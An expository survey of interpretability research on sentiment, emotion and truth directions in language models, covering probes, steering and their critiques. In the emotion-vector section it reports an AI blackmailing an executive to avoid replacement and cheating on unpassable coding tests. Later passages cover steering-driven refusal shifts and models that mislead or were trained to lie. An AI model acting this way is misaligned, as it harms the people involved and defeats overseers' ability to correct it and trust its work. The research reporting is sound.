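A model must move sentiment information from the words that express it to the token where it makes its prediction. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found nine attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's predictions on the toy film reviews. Some of these heads read the adjective and the verb directly from the last token. Others copy the sentiment to the word "movie" in "This movie is", which expresses no sentiment itself, and later heads read it from there.

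In the mood stories, Pythia-2.8b had to keep track of two people with opposite attitudes. Important heads attended mainly to the comma after a phrase such as "John hates parties," and less to the words before it. To measure the comma's contribution, the researchers fixed the attention patterns, so that every head attended to the same positions, and replaced the information at those positions with information from a story with the opposite attitudes. Replacing it for the whole phrase, including the comma, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing it for the words alone reduced the difference by 38%, and for the commas alone by 37%. The commas therefore carried about as much usable information about the person's attitude as the words did.

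The model relied more on such summaries when the relevant phrase was further back. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each statement of preference, which now ended in a full stop. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 1.15 with 22 extra tokens, so the full stops then mattered slightly more than the words they summarised.

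For real reviews, the researchers selected Treebank sentences that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the DAS direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy, and ablating random directions at all tokens changed accuracy by less than one point.

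Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, barely more than the 18 points lost by removing only the sentiment direction there. Most of what the commas contributed to this task therefore seems to lie along that direction. The commas account for nearly half of the direction's total effect on accuracy (18 of 38 points), but only a quarter of its effect on logit difference (a drop of 18%, compared with 71% in total).

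Tigges and colleagues call this pattern the summarization motif. It plausibly arises because GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The comma is the first place where the whole clause is available, including any "not" or "hardly" that changes the meaning of a later word. Once the model has stored the result there, it can use that one position when processing later tokens instead of combining the words again. The original words still matter, so the summary is only a partial bottleneck. The motif is also a practical reason to probe statements at their final full stop, where the model may have collected what it computed about the sentence.

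### Where one direction falls short

Even in the toy film reviews, the sentiment direction accounts for only part of the model's behavior. When Tigges and colleagues patched the nine-head circuit at the adjective and verb along this direction only, 58% of the predictions flipped, compared with 97% when they patched all directions. They suspected that their direction might be the common part of several more specific sentiment directions.

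*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Di Palma and colleagues (2025) probed Llama models layer by layer and showed that linear classifiers can decode sentiment across layers and model sizes. This result does not settle whether sentiment is confined to a single direction, because a classifier needs only one direction that separates the classes. It can succeed whether or not the rest of the activation also carries sentiment.

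Du and colleagues, writing in October 2026, measured what remains after the shared direction is gone. With GPT-4o they wrote 221 outlines of events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, which they expressed in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic, restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children, peers). This gave 3,536 short texts. For each event s and usage u they subtracted the model's activation for the negative version from that for the positive one:

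Δ(s,u) = h(positive) − h(negative).

The shared direction is the sum of these differences over the training events, scaled to length 1. In a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average difference for new events had a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with this direction. So the events have a common direction, and it holds across tones and audiences. For a single pair of texts, the direction accounted for 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and removing it left 83% to 91% of the length. For example, removing a part that makes up 20% of the squared length leaves √0.8, or about 89%, of the length. The averages align more closely with the shared direction than single pairs do because averaging over many events cancels what is peculiar to each one.

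The remainder, the part of the sentiment difference that the shared direction misses, can be large simply because the positive and negative versions of an event differ in many words. Du and colleagues tested whether it also depends on tone and audience. They averaged the remainders for each tone and audience over the training events, then assigned the remainders for new events to the nearest average. Accuracy was 11 to 36 percentage points above a strict shuffled baseline for tone and 5 to 33 points above it for audience. The remainder is therefore partly systematic, and the difference between a good and a bad outcome takes a somewhat different form in casual writing than in formal writing.

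One intervention removed a three-dimensional tone or audience subspace from the remainders. The measures of usage structure fell to between 46% and 64% of their original level, while removing random subspaces left them almost unchanged. Because the intervention changed saved activations rather than a running model, it confirms where the information lies but doesn't show that the model uses it.

In their steering experiment, they prompted Llama for a sentence in one tone and added a direction for another tone to its activations, after removing any component along the shared sentiment direction. GPT-4o then compared the outputs blindly with those from four controls, including a random direction and the wrong tone. It preferred the steered output in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and 150 of 152 steered outputs kept the positive or negative outcome that the prompt had requested. The result was nearly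 the same with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The added vector was large. With 4,096 numbers per activation, it works out to about 78% of the activation's length. The experiment shows that tone can vary while polarity stays fixed, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Positive and negative are coarse categories. Fear and sadness are both negative, but they lead people to act differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched for separate directions for different emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

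Researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories, spread over 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over every story from its 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion vector is the average for one emotion minus the average across all emotions, so it is a difference-in-means direction that contrasts one emotion with the others. To reduce unrelated variation, the researchers also removed the main axes along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

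The instructions for the stories banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. This partly answers Keeman's objection in *Whether, Not Which* (2026) that earlier studies of emotion in language models had all used texts with explicit emotion words and might have found detectors for those words. The ban still leaves some verbal clues, and Barenholtz found that averaged static word vectors reproduce much of the decoding evidence.

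Some of the tests change very little of the wording, which leaves few surface cues that could explain the results. In two versions of one prompt that differ by a single digit, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The projection on the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference in early layers, but in later layers it was higher for the dangerous dose. Negation followed the pattern that Tigges and colleagues had found for sentiment. At the emotion word, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar projections in early layers, but in late layers the projection for the negated version dropped to nearly zero.

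Steering changed the model's choices as well as its tone. The model chose between pairs drawn from a list of 64 activities, and its choices were used to compute an Elo rating for each activity, the score used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 212 points corresponds to winning about 77% of comparisons.

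They also steered the model in tests of misconduct. In one, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one was too aware of being tested to ever blackmail anyone. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, changing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. These strengths are far smaller than the one Du and colleagues used, so extreme activations are a less likely explanation for the effects.

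A single positive-to-negative axis would not predict these results, because steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced it, because the model then exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. The main axis of variation among the emotion vectors does correspond to valence, and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings, but it accounts for only 26% of the variance. The next axis, which accounts for 15%, corresponds to arousal, the intensity of an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this arrangement surprising, and expect that a simple embedding model might produce something similar.

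Their main claim is that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations causally influence what it does. They call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions" and state that it does not imply any subjective experience. They do not claim that emotion vectors are the only cause of blackmail or cheating, or that emotions have a special status among the concepts a model represents.

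They also found no persistent emotional state. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. They also trained a probe to detect emotions that speakers hid or did not express. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues, and they do not treat it as evidence of a persistent emotional state.

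### Do emotion directions act through vocabulary?

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that steering with an emotion direction changes behaviour by making certain words more or less likely, and that these words then determine what the model does. They studied Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Using texts labelled with 27 emotions, they computed a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activation for neutral texts from the average for texts with that emotion. They then used ridge regression to find one axis for valence and one for arousal in the space of these vectors.

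To test the axes on new material, Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto them. The results correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the difference to context, since a word in isolation indicates how pleasant something is better than how intense it is. Steering the model in each direction along the valence axis changed the valence of its writing by +0.75 and −0.73 on a five-point scale. Steering along the arousal axis changed its arousal by +0.50 and −0.16.

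Steering along the arousal axis also changed how often the model refused. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 8% to 86% on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, and raising arousal cut refusals of the harmful requests in HarmBench from 87% to 5%. Steering along random directions had no such effect. Sun and colleagues call their explanation lexical mediation. They argue that refusals depend on words such as "sorry" and "can't", and compliant answers on words such as "sure" and "Here". These two groups of words lie in different regions of the valence-arousal plane, so steering changes how likely the model is to produce them.

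The arithmetic is simplest at the last layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the logit of a token t is the dot product of its output vector u_t with the activation h. Adding αθ to the activation therefore changes the logit by

α(u_t · θ).

Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" are equally likely openings, and their output vectors have dot products of −0.5 and +0.5 with the arousal direction. Steering with α = −2 raises the logit of "Sorry" by 1 and lowers that of "Sure" by 1, which makes "Sorry" e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "Sure". An answer that opens with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal. Steering could therefore increase refusals even if lower arousal doesn't change how the model treats the request.

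Sun and colleagues present the idea as one explanation, and it fits refusals well because a few opening words largely determine whether a model refuses. The Claude emotion vectors also affect vocabulary, since the "desperate" vector directly raises the logits of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". The cheating is harder to explain through vocabulary. In one programming task, steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from 30% to 100%, yet Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear signs of desperation or other emotion in the steered transcript they examined. Calm-sounding text can still contain subtler changes in word choice, but no stock phrase marks a program as dishonest the way "sorry" marks a refusal.

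## The first truth probes and the objections to them

Unlike the sentiment of a review, the truth of "Tripoli is a city in Libya" cannot be read from the words alone, so a model can assess it only if its training supplied the fact. Between December 2022 and June 2023, three groups reported that a model's activations encode whether a statement is true and that simple methods can extract or even use this information. By the end of 2023, two papers had argued that some of these methods find something other than truth.

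### A classifier trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, begin by arguing that a model might track whether the last statement was true because this would help it predict the next words. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets.

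Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true statements from tables of facts and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, for example by changing hydrogen's atomic number from 1 to 34. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

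The researchers ran each statement through one of two Meta models, OPT-6.7b or Llama-2-7b, and saved the activation at the end of the statement. They then trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to predict from that activation whether the statement was true. This classifier is not linear, so its success does not identify a truth direction.

They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. With the best of five layers, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama-2. Llama-2's accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. The same classifier reached only 54% on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller model, so crude cues in the wording probably don't explain the result. But the BERT comparison doesn't rule out that the larger models simply register which names often occur together, such as a city and its country.

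Azaria and Mitchell also compared the classifier with the probability that OPT assigns to a whole sentence. That probability depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The classifier scored the false sentence at 0.03 and the true one at 0.90. It did worse with unusual vocabulary, scoring "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" at 0.05, although "basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player. These examples come from a list of only 14.

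On 245 sentences generated by OPT, the classifier's accuracy was at most 64%. It labelled too many of them true, so the researchers used some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold, which raised accuracy to 71%. The method is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each question together with each possible answer and choosing the answer with the highest score.

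### Contrast-consistent search

A classifier of this kind needs labels, and people can only label statements they know to be true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches for a direction along which the two get opposite scores.

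*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into one text that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻), and saves the activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Without this normalisation, a probe could satisfy the rule that the two answers' probabilities must sum to 1 by giving every "Yes" a probability of 1 and every "No" a probability of 0, whatever the question.

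The probe turns a normalised activation φ̃(x) into a probability p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b). Training chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. For the question about cats, different probes might give these values:

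| p("Yes") | p("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A probe could satisfy the consistency term by always outputting 0.5, or the confidence term by always outputting 0, so the loss needs both. To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the top row this gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". The bottom two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the labels and reported the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe's reported accuracy can never fall below 50%.

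"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, common sense and reading comprehension. One model had been trained on nine of the datasets, so it was left out of the averages. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one label, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS reached 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the same left-to-right design as GPT-2 and Llama.

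The directions transferred well. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it had not just learned which label was more common in its training set. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They had hoped the model would imitate the errors, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. They did not test models that were actively lying.

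### Inference-time intervention

Neither of these methods shows that a model uses what the probe finds. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do by changing their activations while they wrote answers. It used LLaMA-7B, Meta's model from early 2023, and two chat models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

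They trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head, using questions joined to true or false answers. In LLaMA-7B many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model generated, changed each selected head's output z to

z + ασθ.

Here θ is the head's difference-in-means direction from false to true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. They chose α = 15. A shift of 15 standard deviations is very large for a single head, so the intervention may have put the model in states that ordinary text never produces.

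The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, since a model could avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". The intervention raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. Vicuna also became more evasive, as its share of informative answers works out to 93% before the intervention and 84% after.

How much the intervention raised the score depended on the direction used. On LLaMA-7B, the score was 30.5% without intervention and 42.3% with the difference in means. It was 34.8% with the weights of the linear probes, 33.4% with a CCS direction and 31.2% with random directions. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, however, putting solved examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention.

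The model improved much less when it only had to rank answers that the researchers supplied. Alpaca's accuracy on this version rose from 27.8% to 31.9%, so the shift seems to affect what the model writes more than how it compares true and false answers. Without refitting, the same directions raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 4.7 and 1.5 points on two trivia benchmarks. These modest gains suggest that the directions reflect more than the quirks of TruthfulQA.

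### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the larger LLaMA-30b and obtained similarly good results on held-out topics. They then tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy at the fourth-last layer was:

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
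|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 82% | 77% |
| Negated, with no negated sets in training | 37% | 46% |
| Negated, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 57% | 63% |

An accuracy of 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing, shows that the classifier was making a systematic error. It tended to give a negated statement the label that was correct for the original, as if the word "doesn't" were not there. A feature that tracks only whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would produce this pattern.

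The best reply is that the original classifier was trained only on affirmative statements, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out, so nothing in its training ruled out such features. The paper explains the result by proposing that models have two relevant directions, one of which reverses under negation. On this view, the test shows that the probe was badly trained, but not whether the model represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably give better probes, but they doubt that it would be enough.

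Their reason is that a supervised probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute. Among such statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and easy to check online", "commonly believed" and "accepted by scientists". People often cannot confidently label the statements that would separate these properties. This seems too pessimistic about common belief, since TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly, and researchers can confidently label those answers false. Statements that separate truth from expert consensus are harder to find.

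Levinstein and Herrmann also object that an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. An investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices could forecast the opposite of whatever the uncle says. The forecasts would be accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they would not be the uncle's beliefs, because he does not act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt Harding's (2023) requirement that a pattern of activations counts as a representation only if the system uses it. The intervention by Li and colleagues is evidence of such use, though the size of the shift weakens that evidence.

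CCS did even worse in their tests. They trained it on simple statements paired with their negations, and its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, although its loss was close to zero. At the fourth-last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. It had learned to detect the word "not", which normalisation should have prevented.

However, the probe in this experiment was a small neural network. A linear probe could hardly have separated the sentences this way, because normalisation gives both groups the same average projection on every direction. The example therefore does not show that linear CCS fails for the same reason. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings, and none worked.

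### Why any feature can satisfy the consistency loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logic behind CCS does not single out truth. Let h(q) be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

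Then 1 − p(x⁻) equals p(x⁺), so the consistency loss is 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers depend only on the number of letters.

Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Take any probe and any other way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace both of the probe's probabilities by 1 minus their value, which turns 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.05 and 0.95. The probe now gives the other set of answers, and its loss is unchanged. (The theorem uses a corrected loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

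The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them for a given model or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they test what training finds in practice with experiments on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and two versions of Google's T5.

The simplest experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and k-means at judging the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Both texts in a pair ended in the same word, so a probe could separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts only by how that word combined with the label before it.

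They then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave a review, and stated at random that Alice thought it was positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned version of T5 showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

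In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that she misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, though they classified texts on other topics well. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers in a form that a linear probe could use. These results do not rule out a truth direction, because only the search without labels failed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that after normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. The consistency loss may also have contributed little, since simple PCA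 on the differences between paired activations, which ignores consistency, averaged 70.1% in the original study, almost as much as CCS.

The experiment with Alice's stated opinion also has other possible explanations. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the label at the end of the prompt. The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice, which made her opinion the most likely next word, so the experiment cannot distinguish a representation of her view from a prediction of the next word.

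Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs would be just as consistent. Neither side had counted such features in a real model.

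### What a truth probe might track instead

The objections leave several features that could pass for truth on a simple dataset:

- Likely text. True statements are often more probable than false ones, but not always. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a higher probability than "The world is round and rotates". The classifier scored them at 0.03 and 0.62, so it was not simply following probability.
- Common belief. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann consider not clearly true. Where labels contain popular errors, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth.
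- A close association between two names. "Tripoli" and "Libya" often occur together, and a false statement made by swapping in another country usually breaks the association. A probe that tracked it would do well on affirmative statements and get their negations wrong.
- Someone's stated opinion. A model that predicts what Alice will write has a use for her view of a review, whether or not she is right.

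A further problem for probes meant to detect lies is that a statement can deceive without being false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-source models can reliably mislead without stating a falsehood. Even for outright lies, a detector's performance depends on how the lying arises. In the tests for *Did you lie?*, detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt asked for lies, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training.

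To test whether a probe detects truth rather than text likelihood or the association between names, researchers need statements where these properties differ. Examples are a false sentence that is likely to appear in text and a negated sentence that still contains two closely associated names. Marks and Tegmark built their curated datasets of simple statements partly for this purpose.

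## Truth in simple factual statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for a model to know the answer. The first version of their paper (2023) covers two models with 13 billion parameters, the original LLaMA and Llama-2. The revised version (2024) covers Llama-2 in its 7B, 13B and 70B sizes. Most of the curated statements follow a short template:

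| Dataset | Example | Truth value | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Zagreb is in Japan. | False | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Zagreb is not in Japan. | True | 1,496 |
| Translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | False | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | True | 354 |
| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | True | 1,980 |
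| Smaller than | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. | False | 1,980 |

For each city with more than 500,000 inhabitants, the researchers wrote one true and one false statement about its country. To remove an easy cue, they drew the false country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is about as likely to be true as false. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted ambiguous ones. The comparisons use only the number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine, without multiples of ten, because the original LLaMA-13B represents the sizes of numbers unevenly. Inside the model, the gap between one and ten is much larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, and would have dominated the plots.

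Two other datasets join pairs of city statements with "both … and" or "either … or". In the "both … and" dataset, each part is true with probability 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, independently of the other, so both parts are true half the time.

Some cues remain, such as the number words that determine whether each comparison is true. The statements are also supposed to be uncontroversial, but one of the sample true statements places Sevastopol in Ukraine, which Russia disputes.

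Marks and Tegmark also used three messier collections as harder tests: 1,200 statements about companies, 4,450 claims written by a version of GPT-3 and labelled by people, and 31,960 statements from CounterFact, a collection of factual associations. One of the GPT-3 claims labelled "true" is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

### Locating the relevant activations

A model produces an activation for every token of a statement at every layer, and the researchers used activation patching to decide which activations to study. Their prompts show several statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". In one prompt, the new statement is that the Spanish word "uno" means "floor", and the researchers patched in activations from the same prompt with the correct translation, "one".

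The copied activations that moved the verdict towards TRUE came from three places. One was the word that differed between the prompts, where the activation probably just represents "floor" or "one". Another was the end of the whole prompt, in later layers. In the original LLaMA-13B, converting those activations directly into token scores ranked "true", "True" and "TRUE" highest, so these activations already encode the answer the model is about to give.

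The most interesting effect was at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it, where it covered layers 8 to 14 in Llama-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model computes the statement's truth value in these layers and stores it at the closing punctuation, much as GPT-2 and Pythia summarise the sentiment of a clause at its comma. The 7B and 13B models showed this pattern for both cities and translations, but the 70B model showed it only for cities. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the activation at the final full stop for their plots and probes.

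### What the plots show

When Marks and Tegmark plotted each curated dataset along its first two principal components, the true statements formed one group and the false ones another. In the original LLaMA-13B, the first few components held nearly all the truth information that a linear probe could use. After the researchers removed those components, logistic regression could recover almost none of it from the rest.

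This clean separation depends on the templates. When every sentence has the same form, truth is one of the few things that vary, so it is likely to appear among the leading components. In the messier collections, the leading components often reflect sentence structure instead, and the company statements fall into three clusters because they follow three templates.

The plots show no useful structure in the earliest layers. The separation emerges quickly in the early middle layers, and somewhat later for the "both … and" statements, which require the model to combine two facts.

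The direction from false to true statements can differ between datasets. In Llama-2-13B, the direction for "larger than" statements is opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, whereas in the 70B model the two datasets share a direction. For the cities and negated cities datasets in the 13B model, the two directions are opposite at layer 6, roughly at right angles at layer 11 and aligned by layer 15.

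Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations for this. The models might have no truth direction, only features that each happen to match truth on one dataset, such as the size of a number or the association between a city and a country. They might represent the truth of comparisons, translations and negated statements along separate directions. Or they might have a single truth direction together with other features that match truth on some datasets and its opposite on others, so that the visible axes are mixtures of truth and these features. Marks and Tegmark lean towards the third explanation, which they call misalignment from correlational inconsistency, but say that it remains uncertain.

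### Separating truth from likely text

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so it has to represent how likely a continuation is. To check whether their probes found only this, Marks and Tegmark built a control set with no factual statements. They had the original LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens on arbitrary topics, including a market report on sweaters and a programmer's question about Python. Each passage ends with either the token to which the model gave the highest probability or the one it ranked 100th. A probe trained on these passages learns to tell likely text from unlikely text.

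Affirmative statements are a poor test of whether a probe tracks truth or probability, because the true completion is usually also the likely one. In the two negated datasets, truth correlates negatively with the probability of the statement (−0.63 and −0.89). After "The city of Chicago is not in", the name of Chicago's country is still a likely continuation, but it makes the sentence false. The original LLaMA-13B's top continuation of "China is not a country in" was "Asia". A probe that followed probability would tend to classify true statements in these datasets as false and false ones as true.

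The number comparisons are a different test because truth and probability are almost uncorrelated in them. For example, the same model assigned a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

The probes trained on the control set beat chance on some datasets but generally did poorly, especially on negated statements and comparisons. Probes trained on true and false statements did better. So likelihood alone can't explain the truth probes' accuracy, although it could contribute where truth and likelihood agree.

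### How logistic regression can miss the direction

A probe can classify every statement correctly even if its direction differs from the concept's direction. This happens when the data also varies in a second feature whose direction is not at right angles to the concept's.

Suppose that truth lies along (1,0) and that a second feature, perhaps how common the words are, lies along (1,1). The activation for a statement is

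x = t(1,0) + f(1,1),

where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is 2 or −2 regardless of truth. The true statements then lie at (3,2) and (−1,−2), and the false ones at (1,2) and (−3,−2).

Logistic regression can separate these points perfectly. On such data it converges on the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which here is (1,−1). Both true statements score 1 on this direction and both false ones score −1. The second feature doesn't affect the scores, since (1,−1)·(1,1) = 0, but the direction is 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

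The difference in means is (1,0) − (−1,0) = (2,0), which points exactly along the truth direction because the second feature averages to zero in both classes. With a threshold of zero, however, it classifies only half of these points correctly. The false statement at (1,2) scores 2, while the true one at (−1,−2) scores −2.

The covariance correction fixes the classification. If each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.1, the covariance matrix around the class means and the corrected weights are

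Σ = [4.1, 4; 4, 4.1], Σ⁻¹(2,0) ≈ (10.1, −9.9),

which is almost the same direction as (1,−1). Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected probe and logistic regression agree on average when both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The advantage of their method is that it keeps the two vectors apart. They use Σ⁻¹θ to classify new statements from the training dataset, where the second feature varies in the same way, and θ itself for other datasets and for interventions.

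Because of the tilt, steering along the logistic regression direction changes f as well as t. Adding (2,0) to the false statement at (1,2) gives (3,2), the true statement with the same value of f. The logistic regression direction, rescaled to raise the probe's score from −1 to 1, is (1,−1). Adding this to the false statement instead gives (2,1), which makes the statement true (t = 1) but also lowers f from 2 to 1.

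Difference in means works only if the second feature is balanced between the classes. If f averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the difference in means becomes (4,2), a mixture of both features. In a dataset of negated statements, where f might average −1 for true and 1 for false, it becomes (0,−2). Pooling equal numbers from the two datasets gives (2,0) again, which is a reason to train on statements together with their negations. If the third explanation for the plots is right, doing so should produce better directions in real models too.

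### Transfer between datasets

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. The original LLaMA-13B reached at least 92% with every training method. These results are hard to explain by a feature such as the size of a number, which is irrelevant to whether "silla" means "neighbor". They are also evidence against memorised vocabulary as an explanation, because the probes' training data contained no Spanish words.

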